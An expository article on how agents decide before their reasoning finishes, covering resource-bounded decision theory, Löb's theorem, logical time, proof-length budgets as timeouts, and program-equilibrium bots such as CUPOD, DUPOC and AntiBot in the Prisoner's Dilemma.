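# Deciding before all the reasoning is finished: logical time, proof-length limits and timeouts

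## Why an agent may have to act before its reasoning is finished

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a computer program, should choose among actions given its beliefs and values. The standard theory assumes that reasoning takes no time or effort, so an agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic already knows everything that follows from them, and only new information from the outside world can change its mind. Actual reasoners work out consequences one step at a time and often have to choose before they have finished. Theories of how they should choose draw heavily on mathematical logic, which has exact results about what a reasoner can and cannot prove.

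Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now*, give a small example. An agent receives a whole number and has to report whether it is prime. A right answer pays $1,000 and a wrong one loses $1,000, but the agent may also say "pass" and collect $1. In their formal version the number lies below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), and the agent has a deadline of 2²⁰ steps of computation (about a million). A right answer is worth 10 units, a pass is worth 1, and missing the deadline costs 10. So a right answer that comes late is worth nothing, and a prompt pass beats it. The schoolbook method, dividing by every number up to the square root, can need about a million divisions of many steps each, so on the larger primes it misses the deadline. (Much faster tests exist. Halpern and Pass set them aside by supposing that the agent has no computer.)

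The agent in this example has all the information it needs about the number. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) points out that, once the number is known, the best possible program is trivial: it either prints "prime" and halts or prints "not prime" and halts. The agent cannot tell which of these two programs is best without doing the computation. Halpern and Pass therefore let it assign some probability to states of the world in which a prime number is not prime. Such an agent could guess, and at the dollar payoffs guessing has a higher expected value than passing once the agent is more than 50.05% confident in its guess. Much of the theory concerns a stricter agent, which acts only on what it has proved and otherwise takes a default action, such as "pass" in this example.

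With enough time, an agent can always determine whether a number is prime, but there are other questions it may never settle. Suppose the payoff depends on whether some equation has a solution in whole numbers. The equation x² + y² = 2 has one and x² + y² = 3 has none, but the general problem is far harder. An agent that tries candidates one after another will stop if a solution exists and will otherwise run forever, unless it finds a proof that there is none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no general method decides all such equations. For any trustworthy set of axioms, there are also equations that have no solution but can't be proved from those axioms to have none. An agent that waited for the answer in such a case would never act, and at no point could it distinguish its search from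 one that was about to succeed.

Even when an agent can compute an answer, doing so can cost more than the answer is worth. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) has a version of the prime-number problem with a prize of $1. Traditional game theory recommends computing the right answer however long the number is, though at some length the computing power alone costs more than a dollar. The computation needed to search for proofs grows especially fast. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider agents that check every string of symbols in alphabetical order until they find the proof they want. The running time of this method grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even with an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100. A better search order can help enormously, and Critch and colleagues note that an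 agent that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, but the agent doesn't know in advance how lucky it will be. People would also pay for information that only saves them computing time. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, yet people would pay for them because they cut the number of combinations to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰.

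An agent may also be unable to finish its reasoning when the long computation is another agent. Suppose two programs each run the other to see what it does before choosing. The first starts the second, the second starts a copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an infinite regress, and faster machines would only go deeper into it. Agents that look for proofs about each other, instead of running each other, seem to be in the same position, with each waiting to prove something about the other, which is also waiting (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). The outcome for these agents is less obvious than the regress suggests, but in neither case can the agents escape by waiting longer.

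The time an agent takes can also change how others treat it. Halpern and Pass remark that a player may care whether its algorithm is faster than its opponent's. Critch and colleagues study a program called DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which cooperates only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against an opponent that would cooperate, but only after a computation too complicated to verify within k symbols. Giving the opponent more computing power would not help, because the limit is on the length of DUPOC's proof. An agent can even do worse because it has time to work out what someone has predicted about it, as in the problem known as "agent simulates predictor".

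### An agent inside a world program

To say anything exact about these difficulties one needs a precise model of an agent that reasons about its own choice. The usual one comes from an online essay, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*; a companion essay, *Controlling Constant Programs*, credits the model to Vladimir Slepnev. It has two programs. The agent program A outputs a decision. The world program U contains A, runs it at one or more points, and returns a number, the payoff. Neither program takes any input or uses any randomness, and A can read the source code of both. The prime-number problem looks like this, with `correct_answer(n)` standing for the long computation:

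```
def U():
    answer = A()
    if answer == "pass":
        return 1
    if answer == correct_answer(n):
        return 1000
    return -1000
```

Slepnev's agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if A()=a then U()=u", for different actions a and payoffs u. It then picks the proved statement with the largest u and returns the corresponding a. In the example, "if A()=pass then U()=1" has a short proof, which only requires reading the first lines of U. To prove "if A()=prime then U()=1000", the agent must also prove that n is prime. If the whole proof is longer than the limit, the agent passes.

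U is a fixed program with a single output, and it does not take the agent's action as an input. A is also a fixed program, so it will return only one of the actions it considers. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so for every action that A does not take, "if A()=a then U()=u" is true for any u. The agent is therefore reasoning largely from false premises. Slepnev's answer is that the statement the agent finally acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting, so the agent receives the payoff in that statement. This argument covers only the chosen action. A proof about a rejected action can be valid merely because the agent rejects that action, and such a spurious proof can lead the agent to reject a better action.

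Giving U a slot might avoid the trouble, but a world can depend on an agent in ways its author did not mark. For example, U might contain a second program, written differently from A, that provably returns the same value. An agent that reasons by proof can discover this and take it into account, but an agent that considers only the places where U calls it by name would miss it.

### Formal proof and its limits

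A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that are precise enough for a machine to check any application of them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) measures a proof's length by the number of symbols in it. An agent's proof budget, k, is the length of the longest proof it will consider.

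The standard system here is Peano arithmetic. Its axioms govern zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which is that if zero has a property, and n+1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Peano arithmetic can describe what any computer program does, because numbers can encode programs and their steps. Numbers can also encode proofs, so for each sentence φ there is a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ, which means that some number encodes a proof of φ. The sentence □ₖφ means that some number encodes a proof of φ with at most k symbols.

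Levine stresses the difference between □φ, a sentence that Peano arithmetic can use in its own proofs, and the statement that Peano arithmetic proves φ, which we make from outside the system. Duclaux and colleagues warn that when a search finds no proof of φ of k symbols or fewer, it does not follow that "not φ" has one. Whenever the search fails for a particular k and φ, the system can prove that it failed, but that proof may be longer than k symbols.

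A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters to a proof-based agent because every statement follows from a contradiction, including that any given action yields any given utility. Soundness is the stronger property that everything the system proves is true. A consistent system can be unsound. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false.

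The consistency of this enlarged system follows from the second of two theorems by Kurt Gödel. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some statements in its language. The second is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Both theorems concern what can be proved within a given system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a statement unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another that has it as an axiom, and mathematicians can argue for the consistency of many systems from outside them. But an agent that reasons only in Peano arithmetic cannot prove that its own reasoning is free of contradiction.

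Löb's theorem extends this. One might expect Peano arithmetic to prove □φ→φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") for every sentence φ, since the implication only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it does so only where it already proves φ:

If the system proves □φ→φ, then it proves φ.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction such as 0=1. The implication □(0=1)→0=1 then amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, and a system that proved it would, by Löb's theorem, go on to prove 0=1. Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had posed in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains: what becomes of a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability? By Löb's theorem such a sentence is provable. (Löb credited the general theorem to the anonymous referee of his paper, who was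 Henkin.)

The theorem matters for agents because an agent that acts on proofs can make an implication of this form true by design. If A is written to cooperate whenever it finds a proof of some sentence φ, and A's cooperation is enough to make φ true, then □φ→φ holds. But an agent with a proof budget can find only proofs of limited length, so it needs a bounded version of the theorem, which Andrew Critch supplied.

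### Three standard problems

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Critch and colleagues use the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same payoffs work for chicken if the 1 and 0 are swapped.

| First agent, second agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
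|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate / both swerve | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| First cooperates, second defects / first swerves, second goes straight | 0, 3 | 1, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates / first goes straight, second swerves | 3, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Both defect / both go straight | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Chicken has no dominant choice. A driver does best by going straight if the other swerves and by swerving if the other goes straight, so each would like the other to be the one who has to adapt.

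Both games change when the players are programs that receive each other's source code before choosing. Neither sees the other's move, but each can reason about what the other will do, and the other's move can depend on that reasoning. Barasz and colleagues trace one early program for the Prisoner's Dilemma to the 1980s. It cooperates exactly when the opponent's code is identical to its own. It runs quickly because it only compares two texts, but two such programs written in different programming languages will defect against each other even though they behave alike. To do better, a program has to work out how its opponent behaves, which again raises the question of how long it should spend reasoning.

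In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

| | Predictor expected closed box only | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
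| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Once the prediction has been made, taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether the closed box is full or empty. But if the predictor is reliable, the agents who take only the closed box are the ones who leave with $1 million. In Slepnev's version, U runs A to decide whether to fill the closed box, so the prediction always matches the choice. A predictor that doesn't have time to run A to the end has to rely on what it can establish about A in the time it has.

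## Logical time: ordering facts by when they can be worked out

Truths of logic and arithmetic don't become true at particular times, but some depend on others, and a reasoner has to work them out in some order. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) introduced the phrase "logical time" for this ordering. A decision is logically later than the facts it depends on, regardless of their order in clock time.

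Demski's first example is a chess player considering a bishop move. The player works through an imaginary game in which the move leads to a loss several turns later, and so leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody ever plays that game, but its outcome is a matter of logic and the real move depends on it, so the real move is logically later than the imaginary game.

The second example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will give a lift only in return for payment in town. Once in town, the traveller will gain nothing by paying. The driver, here the psychologist Paul Ekman, reads the traveller's face to judge whether the promise to pay is honest. In ordinary time, Ekman's judgement comes before the decision to pay. But he can read the face only because he has experience of other people, whose expressions relate to their behaviour in a similar way. On Demski's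 account, the fact that governs this relation is logically much earlier than the scene in the desert.

Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want anyone to define it formally. Any exact content has to come from an account of logical dependence, that is, of which logical facts would be different if some other fact were different. Calling one fact "earlier" than another is therefore a claim about dependence, and it may be wrong.

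### Time of proof

Logical time has a definite meaning in one model, where a machine proves every theorem of Peano arithmetic in order of proof length, shortest first. A theorem's logical time is the length of its shortest proof, and the "past" of an agent with proof budget k contains every theorem with a proof of at most k symbols.

Suppose that one agent has a budget of 1,000 symbols and bets if it can prove that 101 is prime. A second agent has a budget of 50,000 and bets if it can prove both that the first agent bets and that 1,000,003 is prime. With invented but plausible proof lengths, the facts fall out like this:

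| Statement | Shortest proof, in symbols | In the first agent's past? | In the second agent's past? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 is prime | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| The first agent bets | 3,000 | No | Yes |
| 1,000,003 is prime | 20,000 | No | Yes |
| The second agent bets | 150,000 | No | No |

A proof that the first agent will bet has to include the 400-symbol proof that agent finds and show that the agent's program would accept it. The full proof is therefore longer than 400 symbols, and here it is too long for the first agent to find. Only the second agent can respond to the other's bet. The second agent would still be logically later even if it ran on a computer fast enough to finish first.

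Proof length is an imperfect guide to which facts depend on which. It places "101 is prime" before "1,000,003 is prime", though neither depends on the other. It can also give wrong answers about actions that an agent does not take. *Counterfactual Induction* describes an early conjecture that ψ would be a consequence of φ, even if φ is false, whenever "if φ then ψ" has a short proof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where this fails. The world program U returns 5 if the agent takes action 2. If the agent takes action 1, U returns 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if A()=1 then U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2.

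Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 would pay 0, even though it is consistent and one would therefore expect the action to pay 10. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then Peano arithmetic must be consistent, by the definition of U. The agent's search must also have found a proof of "if A()=1 then U()=10". By checking that proof, Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes action 1, and hence that U returns 10. But U returns 10 only if Peano arithmetic is consistent, so Peano arithmetic has proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent system. The supposition is therefore false.

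This argument reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that would have caused it, which is valid logic but a poor way to find out what an action would bring about. If the agent's search has a length limit n, the length of the misleading proof grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, or the agent would find it. The wrong answer therefore comes first when facts are ordered by proof length. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed, as a repair, comparing proof lengths after adding the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This seems to handle the example, but a later note on the post reports a counterexample to this version too. Time of proof is a good model of what an agent can know when it acts, but it is much less reliable for working out what depends on the agent's action.

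### Stronger axioms as a second kind of lateness

A reasoner can also prove some facts with much shorter proofs by starting from stronger axioms. Consider the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence shorter than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. If there were such a proof, the sentence would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove that it is false, since checking the proof is a finite computation. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. This argument takes a few lines in a system with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent". Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence too, but only with a proof at least a googolplex symbols long.

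Some facts about agents cannot be proved in the weaker system, Peano arithmetic, however long the proof. For example, the agent in the counterexample takes action 2, and the extra axiom gives a short proof of this. Peano arithmetic cannot prove it, because proving that a search for some proof fails would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Demski uses this to construct a predictor and an agent that are each later than the other. The agent is later in proof length because, although it reasons in a weak system, it has an oracle, a hypothetical device that gives it access to arbitrarily long proofs. The predictor considers only short proofs but is later in strength because it has stronger axioms. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers the predictor earlier because it uses short proofs, so the agent treats the prediction as settled and may as well take both boxes. The predictor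 can foresee this with its stronger axioms, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent would do better if it acted as if it controlled the prediction, but it cannot recognise within its own system that the prediction depends on its choice.

Demski argues that the two dimensions more or less merge with logical induction. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them the longer it runs. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves that its beliefs can become accurate long before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on any input n proves the claim for that input, but the proof may not arrive until long after day n. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, which takes a finite time, it will give the claim about input n a probability close to 1 by day n. It also learns to trust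 the theory whose theorems it is fed, although that theory cannot prove its own consistency. Extra running time thus gives the inductor some of what stronger axioms would.

The theorem guarantees that the inductor will eventually learn the pattern, without specifying when, so any particular predictor may not have run long enough. A predictor that doesn't run the agent to the end can also be wrong, so the agent's actual choice always adds a little information. Demski finds the same risk in the purely logical model, where an axiom that makes a system stronger may also make it inconsistent, though the risk is easier to overlook there. Mutual prediction is still possible. If an agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, an inductor that has run for much less time can forecast it from what similar agents do in similar situations.

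### When it is better to be earlier

An agent that tries to predict something is trying to be later in logical time than what it predicts. Two agents that try to predict each other are therefore competing to be later, but the later agent can end up worse off. In chicken, the driver who works out that the other will go straight has to swerve and gets 1, while the other gets 3. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the related point that agents have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, which can lead to incompatible demands and is part of the commitment races problem.

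Standard game theory does not specify which player comes first in logical time. Its main solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. Each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so in Demski's terms each player comes after the others. Demski leaves open whether logical time can loop like this or the loop is a flaw in the model.

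### One-shot games as repeated games

Demski's essay also claims that an agent can use strategies for repeated games even when the game takes place only once. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The agent forecasts a decision problem by looking at similar problems that are small enough to work through, including the same game played by versions of the players who have had less time to think. Those games are in the agent's logical past, so they can serve as earlier rounds.

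A simple program for the Prisoner's Dilemma does this. With a small probability ε it cooperates without running its opponent, and otherwise it runs its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs run each other, but each level has a chance ε of stopping, so the regress ends after about 1/ε levels on average (100 if ε is 1%). The innermost copy cooperates and all the others follow. Caspar Oesterheld, who devised the program, calls the underlying idea "instantaneous tit-for-tat" in an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

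Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, prove that a related set-up is exactly equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. Before two agents act, they watch a simulation of themselves in the same situation, in which the simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level there is some probability, say 1%, that no simulation is shown, and the agents must then act at once. No agent can tell whether it is real, and only the real agents' actions determine payoffs. For any given strategies, the expected payoffs are the same as in the repeated game when each round counts for 99% as much as the round before. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

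Cooperation can be stable if both agents cooperate until a simulation shows a defection, and defect from then on. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real and a 99% chance of being a simulation. If it is real, it gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting. If it is a simulation, the agents watching it will defect in response, and the final payoff will be 1 instead of 2. On average, it loses 0.98 by defecting. With these payoffs, this cooperation is stable as long as the device simulates at least half the time. A single simulation without nesting does not produce cooperation, because agents who have watched it know that they are real, and both defect.

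The equivalence also brings over the folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games. If future rounds count for enough, there is an equilibrium for every possible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others can hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. In Oesterheld's example of an unfair outcome, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player averages 1.2 and the second 2.4, and the first accepts this because the alternative is 1. Constant mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. So the repeated-game view shows that cooperation is possible in a one-shot game, but not that rational agents will reach it. Demski accepts this and adds that going up a level does not help, because a repeated game played repeatedly is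 still a repeated game. Kovarik and colleagues are less troubled by the bad equilibria, since they expect players to agree to such a device only if it leaves them all better off.

Agents can also learn from the logical past and still treat the game as one-shot. According to *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, inductors of similar strength that play each other repeatedly converge to correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow a rule for acting on signals, such as traffic lights, and nobody gains by breaking the rule alone. The only correlated equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. Demski attributes this outcome to the agents considering only the payoff from their current decision, which lowers even that payoff. To benefit from tit-for-tat, an agent must also consider that others will look at its choice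 and respond.

Whether the agents look at the same past also matters. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study programs that each run their own simulations. Suppose the simple program above plays against two opponents. If it simulated both, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the number would grow without limit. If it simulated one at random and saw a defection, the program would have no way to distinguish a player who had defected first from one who was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared sequence of random numbers. Each program reads from it how many earlier "rounds" there are, and simulates the others with the start of the sequence removed, so the copies behave as if in an earlier round. They prove a folk theorem for these programs. They also show that without shared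 randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach every outcome available to programs that compare each other's source code.

A commenter on Demski's essay, migueltorrescosta, asked why players could not learn to play a one-shot game by repeating it without memory. They would update their estimates of how likely each move is, but could not consult earlier games when choosing a move. This would rule out tit-for-tat, and so the threats that sustain unfair outcomes. Demski replied that an agent with no memory cannot learn, and that if an agent does learn, its behaviour still depends on the past. In chicken, for example, a learning agent could try going straight, notice that the other player learns to swerve, and keep going straight.

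Learning about an opponent is therefore hard to separate from training it. Another commenter, dranorter, saw some merit in the proposal, because an agent can stay in the logical past by refusing to look at part of what it could calculate. But memory can be limited in many ways at every step, and dranorter conceded that the result would be a mess rather than a well-defined game.

### Different orderings and loops

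The same commenter, who describes themselves as one of the group that first discussed the term, used a variation on the hitchhiker problem to raise a harder one. Ekman has just caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, because it comes from the same person who was lying a moment ago. The traveller has to show that they have since understood what happens to travellers who do not pay, and that they will not reason their way out of paying during the drive. This might be easy if both had the same imaginary series of earlier encounters in mind, because the traveller could then prove that they remembered it. But agents may have no incentive to use a shared series, or may be unable to.

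The time-of-proof model has the same difficulty. Agents with different axioms can disagree about which of two theorems has the shorter proof, and therefore about which fact came first. An agent that believes it moved first in a game of chicken gains nothing if its opponent's ordering puts the opponent's move first.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an online essay from 2024, does without a single ordering. It asks of each pair of decisions whether either one can take the other into account, which gives four possible relations:

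| Relation | What each decision can depend on |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Neither can depend on the other |
| First before second | The second can depend on the first |
| Second before first | The first can depend on the second |
| Loop | Each can try to depend on the other |

Programs that read each other's source code can form a loop, in which each program uses what it has worked out about the other to choose its move. This differs from the circularity of a Nash equilibrium, where a player who learned the other's move would have no reason to change their own, but neither player has actually used that information. The loop is how two copies of FairBot can cooperate even though mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

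Some loops have no consistent solution. The essay describes a program called ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate and otherwise cooperates. If it found such a proof when playing a copy of itself, the copy would find the same proof and defect, so the proved statement would be false. If the proof system is sound, the search must therefore fail, and both copies cooperate. "ContrarianBot cooperates with its copy" is then true, but ContrarianBot's proof system can't prove it, so a larger proof budget would not bring it into the program's past.

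## A proof-length limit as a timeout

ContrarianBot, FairBot and similar programs need a rule for giving up on a proof, and the usual rule is the proof budget k. Critch and colleagues write out the search as a short program:

1. List every string of symbols of length at most k, in alphabetical order.
2. Check whether each string is a valid proof of the sentence φ that the agent is looking for.
3. If one is, stop and take the action that goes with finding a proof.
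4. If the list runs out, take the default action.

An advantage of limiting proof length rather than clock time is that another agent can reason about the result of the search without knowing how the program carries it out. The computer and the order in which the program tries the strings affect whether a search succeeds within an hour, but not whether φ has a proof of at most k symbols.

Critch and colleagues illustrate the effect of k using a program called CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its opponent might be DefectBot, which always defects. With k = 10, CUPOD finds no proof, because a proof ends with the statement it proves and that statement alone is longer than ten symbols. CUPOD(10) therefore cooperates and gets 0, while DefectBot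 gets 3. With k = 10⁹, the proof can be about 200,000 pages long. Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out a rigorous proof that DefectBot defects, and that it would fit within this limit in any reasonable proof language. CUPOD(10⁹) finds the proof and defects, and both programs get 1.

The default action matters most when the budget is too small. The table compares how CUPOD and DUPOC, which has the opposite default, play against DefectBot and against CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

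| Program | Against DefectBot | Against CooperateBot |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD(10) | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DUPOC(10) | Defects | Defects |
| CUPOD(10⁹) | Defects | Cooperates |
| DUPOC(10⁹) | Defects | Cooperates |

With the larger budget, the two programs behave identically against these opponents, but with the smaller one, each takes its default action whichever opponent it faces. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, and DUPOC never cooperates with one that defects. These guarantees hold for every k, so the default determines which mistake a program risks when time is short. Critch and colleagues add that an agent that reaches no conclusion still does something, even if it only delays further.

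A two-symbol alphabet gives 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, but for k = 10⁹ the total is a number with about 300 million digits, so running CUPOD(10⁹) is not a practical way to find out what it does. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove how such programs behave, and check the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. A search can stop as soon as it finds a proof, but an agent takes its default action only after going through the whole list without finding one.

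Better search methods can help a great deal in particular cases. But a method that could always find a proof of length k, if one exists, in time polynomial in k would show that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports new proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but P ≠ NP is still a conjecture.

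### What a failed search shows

When a search for φ fails, it is easy to confuse three statements, which Duclaux and colleagues separate:

| Statement | Example | Is φ true in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| φ has no proof of at most k symbols | φ is "DefectBot defects" and k is 10 | Yes |
| "Not φ" has a proof of at most k symbols | φ is "CooperateBot defects" and k is 10⁹ | No |
| The system proves that φ has no proof of at most k symbols | φ is "DefectBot defects" and k is 10; the proof goes through all 2,046 strings | Yes |

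In a sound system, a short proof of "not φ" guarantees that a search for a proof of φ will fail, but the DefectBot example shows that a search can also fail when φ is true. The obvious way to prove that a search fails is to work through all the strings one at a time, which takes far more than k symbols.

The length of that proof matters for predicting an agent's default action. If CUPOD(k) cooperates because its search ran out, another agent can prove that it cooperates only by proving that the search ran out. Duclaux and colleagues show that k symbols are not always enough for such a proof. Their example is a program they call AntiBot, which is ContrarianBot with the two actions exchanged. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

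As with ContrarianBot, the search must fail if the system is sound, so AntiBot defects and the statement it was trying to prove is true. Suppose that whenever a search with budget k failed, there was a proof of at most k symbols that the program takes its default action. AntiBot would find that proof and cooperate, which contradicts the fact that it defects. Some failures must therefore take more than k symbols to prove.

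AntiBot is built to cause trouble, but the difficulty also arises with CupodTrollBot(k), a fairly ordinary opponent. It looks for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CUPOD(k), defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. Against DUPOC(k) it finds no proof, because DUPOC's code differs from CUPOD's, so it cooperates. DUPOC would also cooperate if it could prove in k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

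DUPOC can easily prove that its code differs from CUPOD's, but this is not enough to prove that the other search fails. If the system contained a contradiction with a short proof, CupodTrollBot could derive anything from it, including that DUPOC is CUPOD. DUPOC therefore has to rule out contradictions with proofs of up to about k symbols, using only k symbols itself. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large k, if DUPOC's search succeeds, then the system can prove in roughly k symbols that it has no contradiction with a proof of roughly k symbols. Whether the system can do this is an open question, so the outcome of the game is also unknown. Either DUPOC defects and gets 3 while its opponent gets 0, or both cooperate and get 2.

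Duclaux and colleagues assume that these proofs do not fit within the budget, then repeat their analysis assuming that they do. In their main library of eight programs, this open question affects the outcomes of two pairings. They also simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population they sampled reached full cooperation under the first assumption, and 95.9% did under the second. The choice of assumption therefore had little effect on overall cooperation, at least in this library.

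Agents without budgets can avoid the problem by using a stronger proof system. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called PrudentBot, which has to prove that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. If the opponent is itself searching for proofs, PrudentBot has to prove that the opponent's search fails. It does this part of its reasoning in a system that has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom. The same axiom would help an agent with a budget, but the programs that Duclaux and colleagues study all search in one shared system, so one of them can prove more only if it has a larger budget.

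### How much larger a budget is enough

Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent system can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every candidate. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that the number of candidates is exponential in n. If there were no shorter proof, an agent would need a budget exponentially larger than another agent's to prove that the other's search had failed.

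A much shorter proof is possible. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length within the system itself, and that Pudlák later showed that it does for a wide class of systems, including Peano arithmetic and the standard axioms of set theory. The method works because a proof of n symbols can contain only formulas of limited complexity. A consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity. It can then prove that the axioms in a short proof are true and that each rule preserves truth, so "0=1" never appears.

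Friedman had also proved that any proof of Con(n) must have at least n^ε symbols, for some constant ε greater than 0. The argument uses the same kind of sentence as the googolplex example. The sentence amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols", so it can be proved only in more than n symbols. It follows from Con(n) by a short argument, so Con(n) cannot have a very short proof either.

For an agent, the polynomial upper bound is the more useful of the two bounds, because it means the agent needs a larger budget than its opponent but not an exponentially larger one. Suppose for illustration that the proof of Con(n) takes n² symbols. An agent with a budget of a million symbols could then prove Con(1,000), and with slightly more it could prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails when CupodTrollBot has a budget of slightly under 1,000.

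The bounds allow the shortest proof of Con(n) to be either shorter or longer than n, so they do not settle what happens when the budgets are equal. Pudlák reports tighter bounds for proof systems with an extra rule that lets a proof name an object once it has shown that the object exists. The lower bound then rises to the order of n/(log n)², and for suitable systems with finitely many axioms, the upper bound falls to a constant multiple of n. These tighter bounds still allow lengths on both sides of n.

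Proving that a search fails may be much harder if the other agent reasons from stronger axioms. Pudlák conjectures that if a system T proves the consistency of a system S, then the length of the shortest proof in S that T has no contradiction of length n is not bounded by any polynomial in n. T, however, needs only about log n symbols to prove that S has no contradiction of length n, because it can apply the general statement that S is consistent to the number n. *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) describes the expected pattern as short bounded proofs of a system's own consistency and long ones for the next system up. If Pudlák is right, an agent with weaker axioms could need a much higher proof-length limit to keep track of one with stronger axioms.

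The conjecture will be hard to prove, since a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Stronger axioms also don't always require longer proofs. Freund and Pakhomov consider a "slow" consistency statement, which is weaker than the usual one but which Peano arithmetic still cannot prove. They show that Peano arithmetic nevertheless has polynomial-length proofs that adding this statement as an axiom leads to no contradiction of length n. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, finds that the general classification remains open, and refutes a criterion that an earlier version of the paper had proposed. Monroe does identify where to look for hard cases, using the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time that a halting machine of a given size can run. If a system lacks such polynomial-length proofs for some true axiom, it also lacks them for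 axioms that state exact values of this function, together with some basic arithmetic, once the machines are large enough.

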